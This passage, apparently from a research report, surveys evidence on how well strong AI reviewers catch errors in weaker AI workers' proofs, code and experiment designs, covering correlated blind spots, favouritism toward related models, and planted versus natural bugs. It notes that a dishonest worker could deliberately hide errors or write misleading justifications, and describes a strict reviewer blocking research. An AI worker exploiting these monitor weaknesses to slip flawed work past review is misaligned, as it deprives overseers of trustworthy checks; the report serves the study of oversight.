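Most of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer reviewers seem to depend less on the worker being weak. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 proofs that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written for recent olympiad problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps, and also counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest worker, with 4 entirely correct proofs out of 72. The three models then reviewed all the proofs, and the table shows the share of wrong steps each caught.

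| Reviewer | Steps by Claude Sonnet 4 | Steps by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Steps by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5% | 74.0% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5% | 74.6% | 78.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.8% | 24.9% | 25.1% |

The two strong reviewers caught the weakest worker's errors only a few points more often than the other workers' errors, a difference in the direction expected from the earlier study. Claude Sonnet 4 missed three quarters of the wrong steps in the stronger models' proofs. Which model reviewed the work therefore mattered much more than which model produced it. This favours using the strongest model for review even if the workers are nearly as good.

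In the pairing closest to the enclave arrangement, GPT-5 reviewed Claude Sonnet 4's proofs, catching four fifths of the wrong steps and rejecting about 6% of the correct ones. Judging a whole proof is easier because a reviewer can reject it after finding any one of its errors, and GPT-5's balanced accuracy on whole proofs was 89.7%. When Pandit and colleagues asked it for the first wrong step, its balanced accuracy was only 70.6%. If a reviewer rightly rejects an experiment but points to the wrong fault, workers will try to repair something that already works.

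These are all proofs and short answers, not the work of agents that write code and run experiments over many hours. An agent's early mistake can be hard to find among thousands of lines of later output, and the reviewer may not see every step. The errors are also unintentional, and errors that a worker deliberately hid would be harder to catch.

### Mistakes that models share

A difference in ability helps less if both models misunderstand the same things. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average pair picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if their errors were random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

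After allowing for other differences, models from the same developer agreed more on wrong answers, by 2 points on the first leaderboard and nearly 7 on the second. Sharing a basic architecture added almost 8 points on the second. But more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and designs. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the two have no publicly stated connection. Choosing a reviewer from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee that it will make different mistakes.

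Shared mistakes reduce recall. Suppose the reviewer solves each problem itself and accepts the worker's answer if the two match. Suppose it also gets 30% of the worker's failed problems wrong. If their wrong answers match a third of the time, the reviewer misses 10% of the worker's errors, so recall is 90%. If they match 60% of the time, it misses 18%, and recall falls to 82%. Kim and colleagues tested this kind of reviewer by using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. A reviewer that also reads the worker's reasoning may do better, although in the example of the primes, Qwen2.5-72B did worse when it followed GPT-4o's reasoning than when it worked out the answer itself.

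Comparing how alike two models are is harder than it looks, because good models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure of the form

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. Suppose two models each get 90% of ten-option questions right. If their errors were independent, they would both be right 81% of the time and pick the same wrong answer about 0.1% of the time. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, κ is (0.900 − 0.811) / (1 − 0.811), or 0.47. The published measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

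Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, the errors that a reviewing model misses may increasingly be ones that other strong models would also miss.

### Favouritism between related models

Reviewers also give higher marks to models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 others, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, with 41% against 51% for Llama-3.1-70B.

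If those scores also held for the written answers, 59 of every 100 answers from the reviewer's sibling were wrong, and the reviewer must have accepted at least 30 of those. Its recall was then at most 49%. The same calculation gives a limit of 67% for the Llama model. The written answers may have been less accurate than the multiple-choice ones, which would lower both limits. In this comparison, the weaker worker's errors were probably harder for the reviewer to catch, because that worker and the reviewer were related.

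All nine reviewers gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. This is a correlation, and the researchers note that to prove similarity raises the marks, they would need to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models by "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the earlier example of 100 submissions, 60% of all submissions and 84% of accepted ones were correct, so the gain was 24 percentage points. Gains were largest when reviewers checked models from other families, smaller when they checked other models in their own family, and smallest when they checked their own answers. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept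 wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

Some of the missing gain may be harmless. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3 models already checked their work in 96% of answers, so a second check by the same model had less to add. When a model has already removed its obvious errors, any reviewer is left with the difficult ones.

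Training a worker on the reviewer's output (distillation) creates another kind of favouritism. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. The three large models then judged which student gave the better answers. Comparing judges in pairs, they measured the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of both judges' rates for that student. If GPT-4o gave its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gave the same student 40%, the average would be 50%, and GPT-4o's rate would be 20% above it.

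The average excess between GPT-4o and Gemini was 24% with one type of student and 28% with another. It was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias isn't universal. The bias was strongest for the smallest students, which Li and colleagues think may learn repeated features such as formatting better than content. This is inconvenient for developers who want cheap workers, because they often make them by distilling a large model into a small one. But the study measured preferences between answers to chat prompts, and the bias was greatest on subjective questions. Its results are better evidence that a reviewer could be swayed by a familiar style of report than that it would overlook a bug in familiar code.

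### Adding a less related reviewer

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) proves that if a family of reviewers can't detect some share of errors, those errors will remain however many reviews from that family are added. For example, if 40 of 100 submissions are defective, the reviewers can't detect 4 of the defects, and each review catches five sixths of the detectable defects that remain, then 10 defects escape one review, 5 escape two and about 4.2 escape three. Adding reviews also increases false alarms. If each review independently rejects 10% of correct work, at least one of three reviews will reject 27% of it.

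*Hard2Verify* offers some practical evidence of the same problem. Pandit and colleagues had a small model mark each proof up to 16 times with little thinking and took a majority vote, which barely improved its accuracy. One review with much more thinking improved it considerably. They suggest that a proof has to be followed step by step, so several hurried readings can't replace a careful one. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which covers AI-assisted economic theory, warns that a false lemma would go unnoticed if both the model proposing a proof and the model checking it accepted the lemma.

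A mix of different reviewers can do better. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of many small reviewers, giving more weight to those they estimated to be more accurate. Using the combined scores to choose among repeated answers from Llama 3.3 70B raised its average accuracy to 87.7%, about the level of a much stronger reasoning model. But their method for estimating the weights assumes that reviewers err independently once we know whether the answer is correct, and the findings on correlated errors suggest that they often don't.

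A developer with an enclave can run small reviewers from other model families outside it. If those reviewers are open models, the developer can also keep its research on its own machines. The small reviewers could return work with obvious faults before the strong model reviews it, though the strong model's recall would then probably fall because the errors that reached it would be harder to find. They could also recheck a sample of the work the strong model had accepted, which is where any errors missed because of shared blind spots would be.

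Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it judges, using questions with known answers. In the enclave arrangement, the developer would plant errors in each worker's submissions and repeat the test whenever it replaced the worker or the reviewer. Recall measured for one pairing of worker and reviewer could be badly wrong for another. Claude Sonnet 4's recall, for example, fell from 62% on its own proofs to 25% on GPT-5's.

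## Can the reviewer find subtle bugs in code?

Strong reviewers now find most of the bugs that people later find in public software, but a much smaller share of the bugs that a good set of tests misses. Published recall ranges from about 10% to 98%. Much of that spread comes from which bugs the researchers chose and how readily the reviewer rejects code.

### Real bugs in large projects

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 bugs that people had found and fixed in 98 open-source projects. They traced each bug back to the pull request that introduced it. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the projects accepted the changes, and people reported the other half later. Each AI reviewer received the project as it stood at the time of the pull request, could search it and run code, and listed the problems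 it found in order of severity. Nobody told it that the change contained a bug. Three other models then decided by majority vote whether any item on the list described the known bug.

The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its first five comments in 79.6% of cases where human reviewers had caught it and 64.2% of cases where they had missed it. A review cost $2.97 on average and took just under ten minutes. Models are improving quickly. Average recall across the two groups of cases was 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and 71.9% for Opus 5, from July. A small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached 78% of Opus 5's recall at 21% of the cost.

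Recall also depends on how many comments the worker acts on. Opus 5 named the known bug in its first comment 42% of the time, in its first five comments 72% and in its first ten 77%. It wrote about six comments per review. Yang and colleagues didn't judge whether the comments about anything other than the known bug were right, so their study gives no false alarm rate.

The open-source results probably overstate how well the reviewers find bugs, because the models may have seen some of the later fixes in training. On 800 more tasks from two private codebases at one large company, recall fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the public ones, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop. An AI developer's research code is also private, so the private results are a better guide to how well reviewers would find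 bugs in it.

Six leading models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of their reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%, so most missed bugs were in files they had opened. In one case from Selenium, a browser-testing project, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do. A weaker model's honest description of its code can mislead a reviewer in the same way.

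The reviewers ran code in only 8% of their steps, so they could still do most of this kind of review in an enclave that forbids running submitted programs. They would miss some bugs, though. For example, Opus 5 installed the build tools and tested the build process, which proved that one program's release lacked a necessary file.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found much lower recall on 174 pull requests from 11 Python projects. The best reviewers, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, each caught about a third of the known bugs, which people had reported only after the change was merged. Both are older models, and they worked from the changed lines without searching the project or running anything. GPT-5 mini caught 33.7% of the bugs in *CR-Bench-v2* and 33.4% of the bugs of the same kind in Yang and colleagues' collection. The two sets may therefore be about equally hard, with newer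 models accounting for most of the difference in the best scores.

Pereira and colleagues also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google. Judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. We therefore can't use the acceptance rates that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their reviewers as a measure of what share of bugs they find.

A reviewer can find more of the known problems in code by commenting more freely. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares several models inside Anthropic's Claude Code. Two of them found 23% to 29% of the known problems, but only 7% to 8% of their comments matched one, so a worker would read 12 to 14 comments for each known problem. With Claude Opus 4.8, 16% of comments matched, but the model found 13% of the known problems. Some of the unmatched comments may have been right about problems that nobody had listed.

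### Bugs that survive the tests

Measuring both recall and false alarms requires some programs known to be correct and others known to be wrong. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, obtained both by having Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, write two solutions to each of 540 short Python problems. A typical problem has a 41-word description and a six-line reference solution. Haiku and the reviewer could see some of the tests for each problem, but not a larger hidden set. Of the 1,080 programs, 60 failed the visible tests, 110 passed those but failed the hidden ones, and 910 passed all the tests.

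GPT-5.6 Terra, from a different developer, then reviewed the 110 defective programs and a random 150 of the correct ones eight times each. Dong counted a program as flagged if any review raised a problem that the reviewer rated serious enough to block the program. A single review caught 10.7% of the defective programs on average, and eight reviews together caught 30.0%. Eight reviews also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs, and Dong's figures imply that a single review flagged about 4.5%. The eighth review increased the share of defective programs caught by nearly two percentage points, so more reviews would probably have caught more.

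These bugs are hard to find because the visible tests had already caught the easy ones. Haiku wrote 170 faulty programs in all, and the tests and the reviewer together stopped 93 of them, or 55%.

The review on its own achieved little. If the measured rates held for all 1,020 programs that passed the visible tests, the reviewer would send back 33 defective programs and about 146 correct ones after eight readings of each. The defective share of the accepted programs would fall only from 10.8% to 9.2%. Adding an instruction to look for what the visible tests don't cover doubled recall to 60.9% but raised the false alarm rate to 36.7%. At those rates, 6.9% of the accepted programs would be defective.

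A stronger reviewer did a little better. With long reasoning, GPT-6 Astra caught 32.7% of the defective programs in four readings and flagged 10.7% of the correct ones. In an exploratory comparison at four readings each, its recall was 11.5 points higher than Terra's, with almost the same false alarm rate. This pairing resembles the enclave arrangement because Astra is far more capable than Haiku, yet Astra still missed about two thirds of the defective programs.

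The reviewer sometimes flags a defective program without understanding the bug. In one reading whose comments Dong kept, Terra flagged 9 of the 110 defective programs but described the actual failure in only 5 to 7 of those 9.

### When the specification leaves the answer open

Three reviewing models read each program a total of twenty times and never flagged 57 of the defective ones. Two models rated these 57 cases and agreed that in 44 of them (77%), the problem description didn't specify what the program should do on the input where it failed.

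Suppose a task asks for the second-largest number in a list and doesn't mention repeats. For the list 5, 5, 3, a program could reasonably return 5 or 3. If the hidden tests require 3, a program that returns 5 counts as defective, but a reviewer that accepts it has made no obvious mistake.

The 77% is tentative. No human rated any of the 57 cases. One of the two raters was the AI agent that ran the studies under Dong's direction and wrote the rating rules, and the other was Astra, whose misses helped define the cases. An earlier classification attributed most of the same cases to inputs that the visible tests didn't cover. A third model, given a slightly different question, rated 38 of the 57 as unsettled, but it gave conflicting answers on 4 of 11 cases it was shown twice.

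An experiment on the specifications somewhat supports the raters' explanation. For 32 of the unsettled cases, Dong had a model add one rule to the specification, based on the inputs that failed but not the expected answers. Terra then reviewed the unchanged programs again. It correctly described the bug in 9 cases, compared with none when given the original specification or one with irrelevant text of the same length added. In 23 cases the added rule contradicted the hidden tests, and Terra described none of those bugs. The nine successes came from only five problems, so they may be due to chance.

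If the raters are broadly right, the low recall is partly due to vague descriptions, so even a better reviewer would miss some bugs. A developer could ask its reviewer to list the cases that a specification leaves open, then have whoever set the task decide how to handle them before the worker starts.

### Why a stronger related reviewer seemed worse

The evidence on favouritism suggests that a reviewer may be too lenient with a related model, and one of Dong's results seems to confirm this. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than Haiku from the same developer, flagged only 4 of the 110 defective programs in eight readings, while Terra flagged 33.

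But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being related, because Sonnet was also more reluctant to block any program. It blocked 3.3% of the correct ones, while Terra blocked 16.0%. Sonnet often mentioned problems without grading them as serious enough to block the program. When Dong counted every problem raised, however minor, the order reversed. Sonnet's recall was 59.1% and Terra's was 34.5%, with false alarm rates of 34.0% and 19.3%.

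The two models also ran under different settings. Dong's software ran Sonnet at a temperature of zero, which removes nearly all the randomness from a model's answers, but let Terra's answers vary. Eight nearly identical readings find few more bugs than one. The gap in recall was 26 points with eight readings but 10 with a single reading. To test whether related models make worse reviewers, an experimenter would need to run both models with the same settings and compare them at the same false alarm rate.

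### Telling the reviewer what to review

Dong's study of scientific code used SciCode, a collection of research problems from 16 subfields, each broken into steps with numerical tests written by scientists. Haiku wrote code for the steps, and Terra reviewed 81 defective and 150 correct solutions eight times each without seeing any tests. Recall was much higher this time, probably in part because the easy bugs had not already been removed using visible tests.

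At first the task text opened with the whole research problem, although each program covered only one step. Terra caught 87.7% of the defective programs but also flagged 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes on the grounds that a single step didn't solve the whole problem. Dong then rewrote the text to name the step under review, moved the wider problem to the end as context, and added an instruction not to expect the earlier steps. On the same programs, Terra then caught 72.8% of the defective ones and flagged 36.0% of the correct ones. The drop in false alarms is clear, but the drop in defects caught could be due to chance.

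A few lines of instruction therefore removed nearly half of the false alarms at no extra cost. In the enclave arrangement, workers submit parts of larger projects, so they should state in each submission which part the reviewer is to judge and what already exists.

Repeated reading was a poor trade-off once the instructions were clear. One reading caught 61.7% of the defective steps and flagged 19.8% of the correct ones. Seven more readings raised these rates by 11 and 16 percentage points, respectively, so the extra flags would fall on more correct steps than defective ones unless at least about 60% of the steps were defective.

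Some of the reviewer's apparent errors may be due to faulty labels. Dong cites an expert audit of SciCode that found contradictory instructions and tests that reject correct solutions, so some programs labelled defective may be correct.

### Planted bugs in an astrophysics toolkit

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Fang Zhou, 2026) reports far higher recall on more specialised code. Its AI agents analyse data from a space telescope that measures the polarisation of X-rays, and they write new analysis tools as needed. Each tool must pass automatic checks, which run its tests twice and scan for phrases such as "fake data". A model from a different company than the coding model's then reviews the code and its tests. A human later decides whether to add the tool to the trusted collection.

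To test these checks, Zhou planted 65 defects in copies of the toolkit and prepared 69 changes without planted defects as controls. Some defects were invented results or tests that could not fail. Others produced wrong answers, for example by flipping the sign of an angle or confusing degrees with radians. The automatic checks stopped 18 defects. GPT-5.6 Sol, the reviewer, rejected 46 of the 47 that reached it, including all 15 wrong calculations that the accompanying tests missed. In 44 of those 46 rejections, it identified the planted defect.

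Sol also rejected 40 of the 69 controls, a false alarm rate of 58%. It mostly objected that the tests were inadequate, and Zhou judged that most of these objections identified real weaknesses. Terra's false alarms in Dong's study look less useful. Dong ran 20 correct programs on inputs that Terra had named in its objections to them, and only two gave a different answer from the reference solution.

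Eleven of the benchmark's 15 wrong calculations came from objections that an AI reviewer had raised during the pipeline's ordinary work, so the benchmark favours bugs that such a reviewer can find. The test set OpenAI used for its Codex reviewer has the same bias. Reviewing only new code also leaves older code unchecked. A person, not a reviewing model, reported that an older, human-written function had been dropping one of the telescope's three detectors.

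Zhou tried eight models from five companies as the reviewer. Each caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the controls. The three GPT models caught the most defects and also rejected the most controls. Zhou chose Sol because it caught the most defects, and accepted its false rejections.

Whether that choice makes sense depends on how often the workers fail. Suppose a lenient reviewer catches 31 of the 47 defects and rejects none of the controls. If 40 of 100 submissions were defective, Sol would stop about 13 more defects than the lenient reviewer but wrongly send back 35 correct submissions. Sol is then the better choice if an escaped defect is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary revision. If only 10 were defective, Sol would stop about three more defects and wrongly send back 52 correct submissions, so an escaped defect would have to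 be more than 16 times as bad.

A strict reviewer can also keep research from being completed. In one run of the whole pipeline, Sol rejected all five permitted versions of a tool, each time because the code wasn't robust enough. For example, it could reuse old output files. The pipeline continued without the tool and delivered 8 of the 14 requested measurements. In two other runs with the same models, the pipeline wrote the tools it needed and delivered all 14.

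### Why recall ranges from 11% to 98%

The table compares the two authors' results.

| Code under review | Reviewer | Recall | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs, natural bugs | Terra, 1 reading | 10.7% | about 4.5% | 53% |
| Short programs, natural bugs | Terra, 8 readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 57% |
| Short programs, planted bugs | Terra, 8 readings | 97.8% | 12.0% | 93% |
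| Scientific steps, natural bugs, step named | Terra, 1 reading | 61.7% | 19.8% | 71% |
| Astrophysics tools, planted bugs | Sol, 1 reading | 97.9% | 58.0% | 70% |

Terra caught planted bugs far more reliably than natural ones. Dong planted bugs in 92 short programs, and Terra blocked 90 of them while blocking only 11 of the same programs without the bugs. Its recall on natural bugs in short programs was less than a third as high. The comparison is not exact, because the planted and natural bugs came from different problems. There is still reason to expect natural bugs to be harder to find, since they have survived by looking reasonable to the model that wrote them and passing the visible tests, whereas planted bugs break code that worked.

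The astrophysics pipeline also had fuller specifications than Dong's short problems, which left many details open. A model directing the work wrote the coder a brief with formulas, file formats and required tests, and the reviewer could compare the code with this brief line by line.

The reviewers also followed different rules for rejecting work. Sol had to judge whether a tool's tests were adequate and could reject the tool for inadequate tests alone, and a reviewer can nearly always think of another test. Terra blocked a program only for a problem it graded as serious. This helps explain why Sol's balanced accuracy on planted bugs was about the same as Terra's on natural bugs in scientific code, despite Sol's much higher recall. Much of that recall may come from Sol's readiness to reject.

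A developer that planted simple bugs to test its own reviewer would therefore probably overestimate the reviewer's recall. It could get a more realistic estimate by using bugs in its own code that earlier reviews missed and people later found, which is how Yang and colleagues built half their test.

### What supervision costs when the worker is cheap

Zhou also measured the cost of writing one tool with a reviewer checking the code. In each trial, Claude Opus 5 directed a coder working from the same brief, and Sol reviewed the coder's submissions. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, as the coder, all five trials produced an accepted tool. The median trial cost $6.50, of which the coder accounted for $0.68. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the coder, seven of ten trials succeeded, the median cost was $82, and the coder typically accounted for 89% of the cost.

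Supervision therefore cost roughly $6 with the cheap coder and $9 with the expensive one. Switching to the cheap coder cut the total cost to about a thirteenth and raised supervision's share from about a tenth to nine tenths. The cheap coder itself cost only 68 cents, so an even cheaper one would save little more.

| Coder | Trials | Tools accepted | Median cost | Reviewer's rejections per trial |
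|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5 | 5 | $6.50 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5 | 5 | $10.80 | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 5 | 4 | $16.00 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 7 | $82.00 | 2.2 |

The cheap coder didn't need more reviews than the others, but with so few trials that could be chance. It may also have attempted less, since none of its accepted tools changed the toolkit's central data-processing module, while nearly all of the other coders' tools did.

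The supervision cost includes Opus 5's work directing the coder, so the reviews alone cost less than $6. Even so, once the worker is cheap, the main way left to save money is to make fewer and shorter calls to the strong models. Each false alarm adds to both the number and length of these calls, because the worker has to revise the tool and the reviewer has to read it again. With the cheap coder, Sol read each tool at least 2.6 times on average before accepting it.

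## Can the reviewer recognise a flawed experimental design?

Strong models recognise most design flaws that a paper states openly, but are much less reliable when judging a single plan with one subtle flaw. They are worst at noticing what a report leaves out. A design flaw, unlike a bug, means that the experiment doesn't support the claim even though the code runs and the numbers are right.

### Right numbers, wrong conclusion

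Suppose a worker tests whether a new training method beats an old one. Each method's score depends on settings such as the learning rate (how far training moves the model's weights at each step), with a standard deviation of one percentage point across settings. The worker tries 50 settings for the new method and reports the best score, but runs the old method once, with an average setting. Even if the methods are equally good, the new one will score about 2.2 points higher, because the best of 50 settings is typically that far above average.

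The code would pass every test, and every figure in the report would be true. Rerunning the experiment would confirm the gap, because the setting chosen for the new method is better than an average one. The result is evidence that tuning helps, but the worker presents it as evidence for the new method. To find the flaw, a reviewer has to ask what else could have produced the gap, and then ask the worker to try 50 settings for the old method too.

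A reviewer can find this kind of flaw before anyone runs the experiment. At the list prices for Claude Mythos 5.1, reading a 1,000-word plan costs less than two cents and 10,000 tokens of thinking cost 50 cents. The two-day training run in the earlier example cost $1,152.

### Choosing between a sound design and a flawed one

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell a sound experimental design from a flawed one. They started with 981 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had selected for talks or special mention. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote up experiments from these papers as proposals, then edited a copy of each to introduce one flaw. A typical proposal was about 1,050 words, and a typical edit changed 2% of the text.

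Models then checked that each proposal was faithful to its paper, that the edit changed the experiment, and that the wording did not reveal the edit. The researchers also removed pairs that a panel of models had solved easily, which left 1,858. Scores are therefore lower than they would be on all the flaws Opus 4.6 introduced.

The researchers sorted the flaws into eight categories, shown here with invented examples.

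| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Confounded comparison | The new method also gets a larger model, so either could explain the gain. |
| Blocked mechanism | A memory aid for long documents faces only short ones. |
| Measurement mismatch | A claim about accuracy rests on how confident the answers sound. |
| Unfair comparison | The new method gets 50 rounds of tuning and the old one gets none. |
| Degenerate comparison | The test is so easy that every method scores 100%. |
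| Unmet theoretical prerequisite | The analysis uses a theorem about independent samples on successive frames of a video. |
| Circular evaluation | The model under test also decides which answers are correct. |
| Data leakage | Some test questions also appear in the training data. |

Confounded comparisons make up 20.5% of the pairs, and data leakage only 2.8%.

The researchers gave each model the research question and both designs and asked it to choose the sounder one. They asked twice, swapping the order of the designs, and counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the original both times. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right. Claude Opus 5 got 77.9% right. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but it declined 7.8% of them, and its score falls to 73.5% if refusals count as errors.

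The order of the designs strongly affected some models' choices. Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66% of single presentations, but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. It was right in exactly one order for 871 pairs (47%), and in 92% of these, its reasoning for the correct choice identified the planted flaw. Opus 4.6 could therefore recognise a flaw and still prefer the flawed design when the order changed. When models were right in only one order, it was often the one with the original design first, and the researchers have no clear explanation for this.

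Some of the models' apparent errors come from faults in the benchmark. People with graduate training in machine learning examined 210 pairs of original and edited designs, mostly ones that strong models had got wrong, and judged 166 to contain a real and consequential flaw. After adjusting for this selection, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark's pairs are valid, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%. In many of the rejected pairs, the edited design was a reasonable alternative to the original. If Opus 5 chose the original in half of the invalid pairs, its score on the valid ones would be about 82%.

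The same people had first chosen between the two designs without knowing which was the original. They preferred the original in 59% of the pairs and the edited version in 35%, and couldn't decide on the rest. This suggests that many of these flaws are hard for trained people to see too. It isn't a fair measure of human ability, though, because the sample over-represented hard pairs and the choice was mainly a warm-up for judging the flaw.

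### Why models preferred the flawed design

Ebadian and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found seven recurring failures. One was mistaking specific detail for rigour. For example, a model preferred an edited design whose captions leaked some of the answers, because that design disclosed the leak while the original left the procedure unspecified. Models also treated common practice as proof that a design was valid, and repeated a proposal's own justification for its flaw as though it were independent evidence.

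In other cases, models claimed to remember the original paper and misquoted it, or applied a sound principle in the wrong place. Some criticised both designs but did not identify the most important problem. One model called the edited design's exclusion of certain failures a red flag when the original came first, but praised the same exclusion for isolating the effect under study when the edited design came first.

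These failures matter for the enclave arrangement because a weaker model can, in good faith, write a detailed, confident and conventional justification for a bad design. In the similar case of the Selenium bug, every reviewer approved the faulty code because a comment explained what it was meant to do. A dishonest worker could write such justifications on purpose.

Hints helped two models considerably on 896 of the harder pairs. The models did better when the researchers told them that one design contained a flaw, and better still when they were told the flaw's category. Showing a model separate critiques of each design also helped, even when it wasn't told that anything was wrong. A developer could therefore ask its reviewer about each of the eight flaw categories in turn. But the researchers' hints were always true. A reviewer asked to look for a confounded comparison in a sound design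 may wrongly report one, and the experiment didn't measure how often that happens.

Longer reasoning also improved every model with adjustable reasoning effort, though by less at the higher settings. Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most other models at their best. For judging designs, using a stronger reviewer seems to help more than letting a weaker one reason for longer.

### Judging one design on its own

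A reviewer in an enclave usually receives one design, without a sound version to compare it with. Ebadian and colleagues tested this harder task on 1,000 of their pairs. Each model scored the two designs separately from 0 to 100, three times each, and succeeded if the original's average score was higher. Guessing would succeed half the time. Opus 5 was again the best model but succeeded on only 68.8% of pairs. The models did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than when they chose between the same designs side by side. Writing a scoring guide for each pair didn't close the gap.

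Even 68.8% overstates how well a reviewer could decide which designs to accept, because that decision requires a pass mark as well as a ranking. Suppose the scores of sound and flawed designs follow bell curves of equal width, and a flawed design outscores a sound one as often as in this test. If the pass mark were halfway between the two average scores, the reviewer would catch about 64% of the flawed designs and send back about 36% of the sound ones. If 30 of 100 designs were flawed, it would accept 11 flawed designs and 45 sound ones, reducing the flawed share from 30% to about 20%. Preventing 19 wasted experiments could still save more than the reviews cost, but the accepted designs wouldn't be trustworthy.

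Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, found a similar weakness in real proposals. They took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and extracted each one's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results. They used the conference reviewers' soundness scores to label 458 proposals unsound and 641 sound. Twelve models judged each proposal alone, first with a standard instruction and then with one to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong. The table treats an unsound proposal as defective work.

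| Model | Recall, standard | False alarms, standard | Balanced accuracy, standard | Recall, strict | False alarms, strict | Balanced accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 25.4% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2% | 5.2% | 66% | 94.4% | 81.2% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 2.8% | 63% | 72.2% | 33.6% | 69% |
| Average of 12 models | 26.0% | 8.2% | 59% | 80.1% | 63.8% | 58% |

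The strict instruction tripled average recall, but it increased false alarms so much that balanced accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, while Opus 4.6 improved, so developers would need to test any instruction on the model they planned to use.

The conference's reviewers had read the full papers, so some of the faults behind the low scores may not have been visible in the plans. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models' average recall against those judgements was 35.2% under the standard instruction, still far too low for a reviewer working alone. All of these models are older than Opus 5.

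### Planted errors in whole papers

Models do better at finding errors spread through a finished paper, although they did poorly at this too until recently. In 2025, the best model in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* found 21.1% of 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were real.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all of his first set, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important information. The best system, GPT-5.5 with long reasoning, then caught 71 of the 100 for about 30 cents a paper. Refine.ink, a commercial reviewer, caught 57 for about $50 a paper, and the weakest system caught 30.

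All the systems together caught 93 errors. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the improvement came from using different models. In Dong's study, repeated readings of code did find more. Refine.ink had a lower total, but it caught more of the errors that the best model missed than any other system did.

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and about seven of those 51 could have matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been about real faults in the original papers, but Litvak didn't check, so the false alarm rate is unknown. He checked only some of the 100 planted errors by hand, and notes that real papers may contain a different mix of errors.

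Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, obtained almost the same recall across eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. Their best system was OpenAIReview, from a University of Chicago laboratory, running GPT-5.5. It reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims, which lets it detect contradictions between distant sections. It caught 71.6% of the planted errors in 24 papers, compared with 59.8% when GPT-5.5 read each whole paper in one pass. Between them, six models using OpenAIReview caught 83.3%.

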